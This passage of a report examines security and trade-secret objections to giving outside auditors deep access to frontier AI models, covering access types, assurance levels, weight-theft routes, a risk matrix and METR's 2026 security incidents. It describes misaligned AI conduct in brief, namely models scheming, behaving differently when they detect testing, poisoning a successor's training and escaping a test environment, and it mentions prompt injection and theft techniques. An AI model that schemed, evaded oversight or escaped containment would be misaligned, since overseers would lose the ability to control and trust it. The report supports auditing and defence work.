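# Security and trade-secret objections to giving auditors deep access to frontier AI models

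## What auditors ask to see and what developers object to

Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, make safety claims that few people outside the company can check. Auditors, often called evaluators or assessors, are outside people or bodies that check these claims. One claim that is especially hard to verify is that a model is not misaligned, meaning it does not pursue goals its developer never intended. To test that claim, auditors ask for things that developers such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI normally keep to themselves. Developers are cautious because access may help someone steal or misuse the model, and because it may expose knowledge that is commercially valuable because rivals lack it.

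By the autumn of 2026 few people on either side still argued that auditors should stay outside altogether. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, called on every frontier developer to let auditors work inside the company and assess its training, deployment, oversight and safeguards as well as its models. On the same day, Anthropic promised such auditors access comparable to an employee's in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), and added that no standards yet exist for what information they should have. The remaining disagreement is about which particular items auditors should see.

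### Weights, activations, records and logs

A language model is a very large set of numbers together with a program that applies them. The numbers are the weights. Training sets them, by adjusting each one slightly, over and over, until the model's outputs score well, and whoever copies them can run the model. In simplified form, one layer of a model takes a list of numbers *x* and computes

*h* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*),

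where *W* and *b* are weights and *f* is a fixed function. The results *h* are activations, which pass to the next layer as its input. Weights stay the same from one question to the next. Activations change with every input, and they are the closest thing there is to a trace of what the model computes while it answers. Auditors who want to work with a model's internals usually ask for gradients as well, which measure how much an output would change if a given weight or input changed a little.

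Training records show how the developer produced the model's weights. They cover the data and how the developer filtered it, the code, the settings of the training run, the behaviour that training rewarded, and often checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Internal logs record the tests that staff ran on the model, the work they gave it, the actions it took, and its chain of thought, which is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Some of what auditors want to know isn't written down, so they have to interview staff.

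### What an audit of an alignment claim checks

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) gives a fairly exact account of what such an audit would have to establish. Apollo, an organisation that tests models for covert misbehaviour, calls a model scheming if it secretly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. It then narrows the question to whether a model ever tries to subvert the mechanisms that align and control it or its successors. A developer that wants to go on building frontier models safely should, in Apollo's view, be able to make four claims with confidence:

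1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no propensity to do so.
3. The model never attempted subversion while the developer used it internally.
4. If the model did reason about subversion, someone would detect it.

The claim about test results is the only one an auditor could examine by questioning the finished model, and even then the answer may be unreliable. To check the claim about incentives, an auditor needs training records. To check the claim about internal use, an auditor needs logs and some assurance that they are complete. To judge whether anyone would notice subversive reasoning, an auditor needs to see the raw chain of thought and learn how the developer's monitors work.

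Two exercises in 2026 put parts of this into practice. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, assessed the risk of misalignment in the AI agents that developers use inside their own companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a four-month project in which six Apollo staff work within OpenAI. They examine training, evaluations, internal deployment and the legibility of the model's reasoning, each of which corresponds to one of the four claims.

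### Three kinds of access

The usual terms for what auditors may see come from Casper, Ezell and colleagues' 2024 paper, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They took "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" from security and software testing, and added "outside-the-box".

Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs to a model and read its outputs. An auditor can use it to run test questions or try prompts meant to provoke harmful behaviour, which the developer's documents alone don't allow. When Casper and colleagues wrote, every publicly known external audit of a leading proprietary model had relied on black-box access, supplemented at most by limited documentation.

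White-box access is permission to examine or alter the model's inner workings, including its weights, activations and gradients. Casper and colleagues illustrate its value with sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the views of the person it is talking to. An auditor with only black-box access who wants to know whether a model answers conservatives and liberals differently can only collect examples and look for a pattern. White-box access also lets the auditor train a simple classifier to predict the user's stated politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, the model probably does not carry that information forward, which is better evidence against this kind of sycophancy than any number of unbiased answers. It is not proof, because a different classifier might succeed, and Casper and colleagues describe such methods as imperfect and under development.

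White-box access also lets an auditor fine-tune the model (train it a little further). Developers use fine-tuning to suppress harmful abilities, but a small number of new examples can bring them back. An auditor can therefore fine-tune a model to find out what it can do without its refusals.

Outside-the-box access is access to information about how a developer built the model and how people use it: code, data, documentation, internal test results and accounts from staff. It lets an auditor trace a fault to its cause. Casper and colleagues point to researchers who examined widely used training datasets and found hateful and sexual material, including child-abuse content, that others had overlooked. No amount of prompting would have found it. Outside-the-box access is a separate kind of access rather than a higher level of the others, because an auditor who has the weights cannot tell from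 them what the developer filtered out of the data or what its own tests found. "Deep access" is shorthand for white-box access, outside-the-box access or both.

Grey-box access covers everything between black-box and white-box access, such as seeing the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word. The most permissive form is what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model through an interface but cannot copy the weights. In their comparison of techniques, full white-box access adds only the ability to copy the weights. Auditors don't need to do that to reach a finding, so much of the later argument is about whether developers can build such an interface.

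### Why outputs alone may mislead

Black-box tests can find failures, but a model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so even a long run of good answers cannot show that there are none. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows which tests are coming can change how the model behaves on those tests without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain its decisions does not help much, since language models' explanations tend not to match the process that produced the decisions.

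Evaluation awareness also makes claims about alignment harder to verify. A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, and a misaligned model with this ability would look much like an aligned one during the test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists evaluation awareness among the main reasons why testing the final version of a model shortly before release is insufficient. Apollo's joint work with OpenAI has shown that awareness of being tested or overseen affects how models behave. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Apollo raised the concern that evaluation awareness might explain the low rates of deception it measured in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo had less than a week with that model. Charnock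 and colleagues think that full internal reports and transcripts could help an auditor distinguish genuine good behaviour from behaviour put on for the test.

Apollo also argues that some of the gravest risks may arise inside the company long before release, for instance if a misaligned model tried to poison the training of its successor. It adds that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the developer's monitors cover every place where it runs, and that an outsider learns nothing about these procedures by exchanging messages with the model.

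Black-box tests are still useful. Charnock and colleagues credit them with finding dangerous capabilities before release while keeping security strong, particularly when the auditor can read the chain of thought and query a version of the model with its refusals removed. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models compete well with white-box ones. However, an auditor can draw only limited conclusions from a black-box test that finds no problems.

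### How much confidence an audit can support

The strength of an audit's conclusions depends on how much access the auditors had, and readers can't judge it from the word "audited" alone. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes labeling that strength with four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4.

AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of a particular system. The auditor relies heavily on information the company supplies and needs comparatively little access to non-public information. Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level reached in practice as of January 2026, and they recommended it as a baseline for all frontier AI. AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information, so the auditor relies less on the company's statements and can assess risk across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the developers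 closest to the state of the art.

At AAL-3 and AAL-4, the auditor makes even fewer assumptions and examines the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. At AAL-4, verification is continuous and the auditor can rule out any significant deception by the company. Ruling out deception requires access broad enough for the auditor to notice if the developer has shown it only selected material. Brundage and colleagues consider both levels technically and organisationally infeasible for now.

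They say access should be proportional to the scope of the audit and the assurance it aims at, rather than tied to a fixed list of items for each level. It may extend to model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. They also accept that many of these details are legitimately confidential, which is why they want auditors to examine them rather than developers to publish them.

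### The security objection and the trade-secret objection

Developers resisted deep access when there were still hardly any frontier audits. Casper and colleagues quote Google as saying, while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act in 2021, that there would "always be better methods" than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. They call the statement unsubstantiated. In March 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended independent evaluation of high-risk AI systems in its *AI Accountability Policy Report*, and treated confidentiality as an interest to weigh against openness.

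The security objection is that what an auditor sees could help somebody do harm. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, partly because some of the information "could be useful to malicious actors". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, raises the same concern about auditors in its report on third-party assessments. It says auditors should show that they can handle privileged access responsibly before they receive any, with strict data handling, confidentiality agreements and access controls. The Forum is especially wary of sharing documents about safeguards, because a detailed description of a defence can show someone how to get round it.

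The trade-secret objection is that access gives away what the developer paid to learn, whether or not anyone uses it to do harm. In its statement, Anthropic gives "compute or training information" as examples of what it considers commercially sensitive. The Forum asks that auditors get "only the minimum information necessary", and that developers protect intellectual property "such as training data and model weights". It also warns that an auditor may be unable to fully reproduce a developer's test results if that depends on company secrets.

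Anthropic argues against publication and offers auditors deep access instead, while the Forum argues for limits on what auditors see. A developer can hold one position without the other, and a reason to redact a paragraph from a public report does not by itself justify withholding it from the auditor.

A dispute in December 2026 showed that a developer can raise the trade-secret objection even after giving an auditor access. METR had examined internal Anthropic data to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, and its report was released with some passages redacted. A House of Commons committee asked for the full text. Pip White (2026) declined on the company's behalf in a letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying the missing passages were "highly commercially sensitive" and "could accelerate other AI developers".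 White accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to verify. Liam Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied under the same title that objections to publishing the text did not rule out disclosing it in confidence, and asked for it again on those terms.

White's wording makes the trade-secret objection partly about public safety, since if faster rivals make the whole field more dangerous, keeping a commercial secret is also a safety measure. Byrne concluded instead that developers were putting competition ahead of public safety. No one in the exchange raised the security objection, and nothing in it suggests that the withheld passages would help someone steal the model.

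The security and trade-secret objections differ in how strongly they apply to each item an auditor might request. Charnock and colleagues, who consider leaks by auditors unlikely and the risks largely manageable, give the fullest account of what could go wrong with each item. Access to activations and gradients could let someone reconstruct parts of a model, perhaps even its weights, while a full account of the training data would mainly give competitors something to copy. They suggest that a developer worried about its intellectual property might therefore give auditors deeper access to the model and less information about how it was made. This approach has limits because one kind of access can't replace another. For example, even an auditor with the complete dataset would find it very hard to detect a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, from the model's outputs.

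The table lists the main items auditors ask to see and the harm developers predict from sharing each one. Charnock and colleagues say that knowledge of a company's security arrangements is itself sensitive, and that auditors with several clients may carry know-how from one client to another. They make both points about auditors in general, and the row on staff interviews extends them to interviews.

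| Item requested | What an auditor learns from it | Harm under the security objection | Harm under the trade-secret objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | What the model can do after fine-tuning or under the strongest attacks | Severe: a thief can run the model and train away its refusals | Severe: a rival gets the finished product without the cost of training it |
| Activations and gradients | What the model represents internally while it answers | Moderate to severe: enough of them may allow someone to reconstruct weights | Moderate: they may reveal the model's size and design |
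| Training details | What training rewarded, and what the model could have learned | Limited: attackers may find gaps in the safety training | Severe: rivals can copy methods of selecting and generating data |
| Internal logs | What the model did inside the company, and whether anyone noticed | Moderate: transcripts may contain hazardous biology or weaknesses in safeguards | Moderate to severe: they may show unreleased research and how the developer builds its agents |
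| Staff interviews | How the company made its decisions, and whether practice follows policy | Limited, unless staff describe security arrangements | Moderate: the auditor may carry know-how to its next client |

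## How outside access could help someone steal a model's weights

A rival would need the training data, the methods and a great deal of computing power to rebuild a frontier model's weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a reported cost of $78 million for training GPT-4. A thief who has the weights needs only hardware to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure its designers fix before training. RAND put the running cost at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could also widely distribute a copy without safeguards.

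The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no documented case of such a theft as of December 2025. Any account of how a thief might get in through an auditor therefore relies on attacks against other kinds of data and on expert judgement.

### RAND's study and the work that followed

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. These fall into nine categories, including stolen credentials, unauthorised code, attacks through suppliers, physical break-ins and pressure on people. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods. In discussing stolen credentials, RAND notes that auditors, like employees, may have privileged access to internal networks, from which an intruder can launch the next step of an attack.

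The study also defined five security levels:

- SL1 is likely to stop amateurs.
- SL2 is likely to stop most professional attackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target.
- SL3 is likely to stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- SL4 is likely to stop most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies.
- SL5 could plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

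In 2024 RAND considered Security Level 5 (SL5) impossible to achieve, and much of the later work has tried to make it achievable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI companies, that is preparing a technical plan for SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first revision of a standard, published in May 2026. Sella Nevo, first author of the RAND study, calls for a national effort to reach SL5 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Current practice falls well short of SL5. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers commit to protecting weights from crime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, and others have made no public commitment.

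RAND's sequel, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), applied the same method to the know-how behind models and listed 44 ways to steal it. It found know-how much harder to contain than weights, because know-how exists in code, documents, conversations and people's memories, while a developer can keep the weights on a few guarded servers. Weights are also large. RAND estimated that a frontier model's weights took up terabytes in 2024, and sending one terabyte over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than two hours. A developer can therefore slow down or notice an attempt to copy them, which is impossible with an idea someone has memorised. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a scheme that would lengthen a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years.

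### Five routes through an auditor

An auditor's login is the most obvious target. An attacker can trick the auditor into entering a password on a fake page, or steal the token that keeps a session open, and can then do whatever the account allows. If the account only allows prompting, the attacker can use an unreleased model, possibly a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests, and collect its answers. If the account reaches the systems that hold the weights, the attacker has a starting point for a larger attack. Employees have logins too, so attackers could use this route even without auditors, but auditors add accounts that the developer opens for a short project and may forget to close.

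An attacker who compromises an auditor's laptop gains more than one who steals a password, because they can wait for the auditor to log in and then act inside the session. They may also find notes, transcripts and unpublished findings about the model's weaknesses. RAND describes how intruders breached the password manager LastPass by exploiting outdated media software on an employee's home computer, recording what the employee typed, and using the password to reach sensitive material. An attack may take less skill than that, since RAND priced a USB cable with a hidden chip that gives remote control of a computer at $180. The attacker can't get the weights from the laptop unless it stores them or can download them, and RAND's benchmark for SL2 already requires developers to keep weights on servers only. Employees' laptops carry the same risk, but a developer controls the software on those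 and may have no say over what runs on an auditor's own laptop, which is a reason to issue the auditor a company laptop.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 commentary from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, warns that the attention paid to frontier models may lead people to neglect basic security measures, such as authentication and resistance to phishing.

A bribed or coerced auditor can give an attacker more help than a stolen password would, such as by explaining away an unusual request or identifying which files matter. RAND notes that recruiters can hide whom they work for. They might tell someone who thinks the company should be more open that copying a file will serve transparency, and that story might work better on an auditor than on most employees. Recruiters can also threaten a target or the target's family. These risks apply equally to staff,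 and the experts RAND consulted broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. How much a corrupt auditor can steal depends on the interface. An auditor who can run analyses but cannot download the weights can pass on what they learn, which may be valuable, but not the model itself.

Sending a copy of the weights to the auditor's own site creates a new route for theft. An attacker who breaks into that site gets the whole model without facing the developer's defences. RAND includes targeting less secure copies among its 38 ways to steal weights, and warns that one such copy can undo otherwise comprehensive security. Developers also create this risk themselves through backups, leftover checkpoints and researchers' temporary copies.

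The closest precedent is the leak of LLaMA, a language model that Meta gave to approved outside researchers in February 2023. According to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), the full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent because of human and technical errors and inadequate protection.

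Finally, an audit may require the developer to add a tool or connection it would not otherwise have, such as analysis software on its servers or an interface that returns activations. A flaw in either can give an intruder access that lasts beyond the audit. An interface can also leak the weights a little at a time. RAND cites researchers who used ordinary customer access to recover one layer, the embedding matrix, of several OpenAI models. RAND's experts disagreed about whether anyone could extract a whole model that way, with views ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible. Tools that developers choose for themselves carry the same risk. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment through an unknown flaw in a third-party tool the company was using, TechCentral.ie reported.

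### The RUSI framework

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert's paper is the most detailed attempt to connect what an auditor can access with what might go wrong. RUSI published it in May 2026 with funding from Google, after three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some of them from frontier developers. It covers closed models, whose weights are not public, and private auditors rather than regulators. Hurel and colleagues distinguish seven risks, and treat an eighth item, weaponisation, as a possible result of the others:

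- Model theft: someone obtains a working copy of the model, either by taking the weights or by distillation, which means training another model to imitate its outputs. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done the latter.
- Capability reconstruction: someone learns enough about how the developer trained the model to build a similar one. US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing details of the systems Google uses to train its models.
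- Model manipulation: someone alters the model itself, for instance by poisoning its training data or planting a backdoor, and the change affects all later users. The example is WormGPT, an openly available model that its creator fine-tuned for criminals.
- Jailbreak or safety bypass: someone gets past the safeguards with crafted inputs and leaves the model unchanged. In the EchoLeak case of 2025, researchers showed that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak private data.
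- Accidental exposure: sensitive material gets out through a mistake, as with LLaMA.
- Credential compromise: someone steals an auditor's means of logging in. In August 2025 Google reported that thieves had taken login tokens from Salesloft's Drift chatbot, a trusted add-on, and used them to extract large volumes of customer data from Salesforce.
- Access persistence: access stays open after the authorised period and someone exploits it. The example is a contractor's unprotected folder of guidance for fine-tuning Anthropic's models, which is closer to accidental exposure.
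- Weaponisation: someone uses the model to cause harm. Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used Claude Code to develop ransomware.

The Access–Risk Matrix rates eight types of access against these eight items. "High" means the access is a primary mechanism for the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means the access makes the attack meaningfully easier, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly or a little. A dash means Hurel and colleagues consider the combination not applicable.

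| Type of access | Level | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Weaponisation | Accident | Credentials | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries, reading outputs | Black- to grey-box | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading model internals | Grey- to white-box | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
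| Changing model internals | Grey- to white-box | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration, such as system prompts | Black- to grey-box | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | Grey- to white-box | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | Black- to grey-box | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
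| Environment and connected tools | Black- to grey-box | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Grey- to white-box | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change a model's internals the riskiest type of access overall, but for theft, their matrix rates only reading the internals "high". It rates queries "medium" because of distillation, and access to computing infrastructure "medium" because an attacker might infer secrets from side effects of the computation, such as timing or power use. The matrix does not count access to training data or test results as a means of theft, although it rates training data "high" for reconstruction.

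The ratings describe how much a type of access would help an attacker, not how likely an attack is. They also do not separate the risk an auditor adds from the risk that already exists, since reading the internals would be just as useful to a thief who had compromised an employee. The dashes should be read with care, because the matrix has one for connected tools and credential compromise, although Hurel and colleagues elsewhere associate the two on the grounds that such tools can include login tokens. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, accept that some of the threats are hypothetical, and say that their examples do not necessarily come from audits.

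They also propose controls for each risk and say who should be responsible for them. Developers are responsible for all the technical controls, such as automatic expiry of accounts and environments that block exports. Developers and auditors share responsibility for contractual controls, such as duties to report a breach. Model manipulation has no entry of its own, even though the matrix rates it "high" for the riskiest type of access. The nearest control is sandboxed fine-tuning, which is listed under jailbreaks.

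### An illustrative calculation

A simple model helps to show how much an auditor might add to the risk a developer already runs. The figures are illustrative, because nobody has published real ones. Suppose that 1,000 insiders each have a 0.01% chance per year of a compromise that leads to the theft of the weights. If these events are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 9.52%,

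where *p* is the yearly risk per person and *n* is the number of people. Anyone or anything with a different risk, *q*, adds another factor of (1 − *q*) to the product before the subtraction. For six auditors who are ten times as exposed as an insider, *q* is 0.1%, and the result is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ × 0.999⁶.

| Who or what could be compromised | Yearly risk of theft |
|---|---|
| 1,000 insiders | 9.52% |
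| 1,000 insiders and six equally exposed auditors | 9.57% |
| 1,000 insiders and six auditors who are ten times as exposed | 10.06% |
| 1,000 insiders and a second copy at a site with a 5% yearly risk | 14.0% |

The second copy of the weights adds about as much risk as 51 of the more exposed auditors, or 513 ordinary insiders. On these numbers, where the developer allows the weights to be stored matters more than how many auditors it admits.

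The independence assumption is unrealistic, because one phishing campaign or one flaw in a login system could compromise many people at once. If individual risks stay the same but compromises tend to happen together, the chance of at least one theft in a given year falls. In the extreme case where all 1,000 insiders are compromised together or not at all, it is only 0.01%. Adding six auditors, each at higher risk than an insider and independent of the staff and of one another, would raise it to 0.61%, about sixty times as much. But the increase in percentage points is nearly the same as when everyone's risk is independent. Whatever the dependence, the six auditors can add at most the sum of their own risks, 0.6 points, and the second site can add at most 5.

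The result depends more on the number of insiders. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have authorised access to weights. Some wanted the number in the low tens, while others thought cutting it that far was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. With 30 insiders instead of 1,000, the starting risk is 0.30%, and adding six auditors who are each ten times as exposed triples it to 0.90%. A developer with tight internal security therefore has more reason to worry about auditors than one with loose security. It has even more reason to object to a second copy of the weights, which would raise the risk from 0.30% to 5.3%.

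Developers can also require two people to approve any sensitive operation, which RAND recommends from SL3 upward. If a thief has to compromise two of the 1,000 insiders in the same year, the risk falls from 9.52% to 0.47%, assuming the compromises are independent. Dependence raises this risk, because a single attack that compromises both people defeats the rule.

### Irreversible losses and the weakest partner

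Developers have a good reply to this calculation. A yearly percentage doesn't measure the size of the loss, and the loss of weights is permanent. Once others have copied a model, the company cannot recall it the way it could cancel a stolen password. If the model is dangerous enough, even an extra half a percentage point of risk may be too much.

The calculation also treats each person's risk as fixed, but a state intelligence service can study everyone connected to the developer and attack whoever has the weakest defences. An auditor's average risk is therefore irrelevant. RAND's examples support this. The operation that planted the Stuxnet malware in an Iranian nuclear facility reportedly began with attacks on five vendors. Intruders based in China entered the US government's personnel agency with a subcontractor's credentials. In 2022, a criminal group reached the login provider Okta through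 one of Okta's own vendors and gained a way into 366 companies.

The Okta case is especially relevant to auditors who work for several developers. METR's risk report this year involved internal models from four companies, and an intruder inside such an auditor might get into more than one company's systems. The lack of known thefts is only mildly reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

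This reply is a strong objection to sending weights to an auditor's site, where the weakest partner's defences would be their only protection. It is a weaker objection to access on the developer's own systems, where an attacker who has taken over an auditor's account still has to get the weights out past any limits the developer has placed on copying. If those limits are poor, the weights are also at risk from every employee with similar access. The argument about the weakest partner also applies to all the other companies and people a developer works with.

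### The exposure developers already accept

Developers already accept some risk from state attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the scope of Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard, one of the tiers in its safety policy. The standard covered attacks by criminals, corporate spies, the company's own employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. Anthropic said it expected to need a higher standard to protect weights from theft by state-level adversaries. A developer may reasonably build up its defences in stages, but in the meantime it risks a targeted state attack whether or not it admits an auditor.

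Cloud hosting adds to that risk. A developer that rents computing power keeps its weights in another company's buildings and depends on that company's staff, hardware and login systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and mentions an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems among the breaches at leading AI companies. Each site that holds a copy of the weights adds its own risk. A commercial host may hold them for as long as the model is on sale, while an auditor's project usually ends sooner.

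Contractors can also expose a model to misuse. TechYes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* cites a Bloomberg report that a group gained unauthorised use of Anthropic's Mythos model. The group used data from a breach at Mercor, a supplier of training data, and access that one member had through contract work evaluating Anthropic's models. The incident supports developers' fear that evaluation work can help outsiders get in, but a supplier that had nothing to do with auditing also contributed. The report describes use of the model but no theft of weights.

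The best-documented exposure comes from products open to the public. According to Aesop Academy (2026), Anthropic says that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and used them to train their own models. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which could pass for ordinary use. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA said that six China-based firms had run large-scale distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

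*Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes how researchers at Xint used a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which condenses long conversations, to move reasoning traces from one model to another. This could make it cheaper to distill a rival system.

Distillation does less damage than the theft of weights. The imitator gets only an approximation of the model, has to pay to train it, and has to start again when the developer releases a better one. A developer can therefore sell public access and still refuse to let the weights leave its servers without contradicting itself. It would find it harder to justify using the risk of distillation as a reason to stop an auditor from sending queries and reading outputs. Unlike the companies behind the 24,000 accounts, which had hidden who they were, an auditor is a known organisation under contract, and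 the developer can log and review everything it sends.

Developers tolerate the risk from cloud hosting and public access partly because both earn them money. An audit brings in no comparable revenue, and much of its benefit goes to people outside the company. A developer that weighs only its own gains and losses may therefore refuse a small risk from an auditor while accepting a larger one from a customer or a host.

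## Security incidents at auditors and developers so far

In August 2026, METR disclosed two attacks on its own systems. It calls both near-misses and believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive (METR, 2026). This is METR's own account, although its outside security consultant, Calif, confirmed the findings on the first attack. Some of the AI companies METR works with saw the text before publication and suggested minor wording changes.

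METR separates data about public models from two more sensitive kinds. The first is transcripts and access keys for unreleased models, models without their usual safeguards, and chains of thought that developers hide from customers. The second is confidential business information, such as architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents. METR does not list weights among this data, so someone who stole all of it would not have had a copy of a frontier model.

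### The stolen key and the exposed database

In March 2026 a METR researcher was running an application with AI agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher had deliberately put it on the public internet behind a Google login, but a flaw in the AI-written code silently disabled the login, and for several days anyone could use the application. An attacker found it, probably by searching lists of newly registered websites for AI-related words, and asked one of the agents for its API key, which lets a program use a model and charges the use to an account. The attacker also set up a way to get back into the server later.

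Over the next three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits, which the developer had given METR for free. METR says it noticed late because its evaluations normally use enormous amounts of computing and produce many odd errors, its internal dashboard did not show all users the requests that the developer had refused for exceeding a limit, and the free credits came with no bill and no way to cap spending. METR eventually worked out that the extra usage did not belong to any evaluation, traced it to the server, and told the developer.

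The key gave access only to public models, which any paying customer could use. The breach could have been much worse, because until 16 March METR was also working with four developers' internal models for its risk report. But the researcher whose server the attacker entered had no access to sensitive models or data.

The second attack was more deliberate. In early May someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to get access to frontier models. The attackers used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses, tried passwords stolen elsewhere, and sent phishing messages to staff. They may have chosen METR for its access to models, which gives some support to the argument that attackers will go after a developer's partners.

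Around the same time, a bug in METR's public website for viewing transcripts could have let outsiders read unpublished results. The bug was in a tool for querying a database, which should have held only material on public models but also contained some sensitive transcripts by accident. METR took the tool offline during its first response to the attack, then put it back a few days later without having noticed the bug. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR paid a reward.

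The attackers had tried the tool in passing. METR found no sign that they discovered the bug, and considers it highly unlikely that they could have exploited it, picked out the sensitive transcripts and downloaded them without triggering an error message. METR has not published how long the transcripts were exposed. It learned of both the attack and the bug from outsiders in May.

### METR's defences

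METR described its defences in February 2026, a month before the key was stolen. Its policy sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within METR. Only the researchers working on an unreleased model may know which developer made it, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even in private conversation. Nobody else can query the model or read its answers. Each evaluation of an unreleased model also has its own private copy of METR's testing code.

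METR checks the backgrounds and references of people it hires, and new staff practise answering awkward questions about confidential work. Its policy covers some easily overlooked leaks, such as a sensitive calendar entry shown on the screen outside a meeting room, or a prediction market bet about something a researcher knows from work. Staff log and review their slips and near-misses.

METR staff log in with FIDO2, a standard that relies on a cryptographic key held on a device. A stolen password is useless without the device, and a fake login page collects nothing an attacker can use on the real one. Most services also accept logins only from METR-approved computers, and METR limits which programs those computers can run. Logs from most of its platforms go to a central system that checks them for signs of a break-in. Outside experts advise METR on security, and METR arranges security tests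 and audits at least once a year.

These measures contributed to METR's SOC 2 Type I certification. SOC 2 is a reporting standard from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. An organisation describes its systems and the controls that protect them, and an independent accounting firm gives an opinion on those controls. A Type I report covers whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months.

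METR's certificate is therefore decent evidence that it had a coherent set of controls when the firm that issued it looked, but not that staff followed the rules the next month. The firm is not required to try to break in, and SOC 2 does not measure whether an organisation could withstand a foreign intelligence service. To find out, a developer has to ask for a Type II report and the results of recent attack exercises, or run its own exercises.

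The two attacks tested some of these defences. Strong logins did not help in March because the key was on a server that was apparently outside METR's managed systems and had a login that did not work. Separating projects did help, because the compromised researcher had nothing sensitive. That separation partly failed in May, when sensitive transcripts got into a database meant for ordinary ones.

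METR's changes mostly address these gaps. It tightened its rules on putting credentials or data on outside equipment, and it now reviews the security of any application a researcher wants to make public. Public applications run on infrastructure separate from METR's internal systems, so a mistake in one should no longer expose internal data. METR also added spending alerts where it could, made its credentials expire sooner, logged more activity, hired a head of security and paid Calif to run more simulated attacks.

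The developer could also have limited the March theft. The theft would probably have ended sooner if the developer had capped spending on the key or asked METR about the sudden rise in use.

### Tests that reached the public internet

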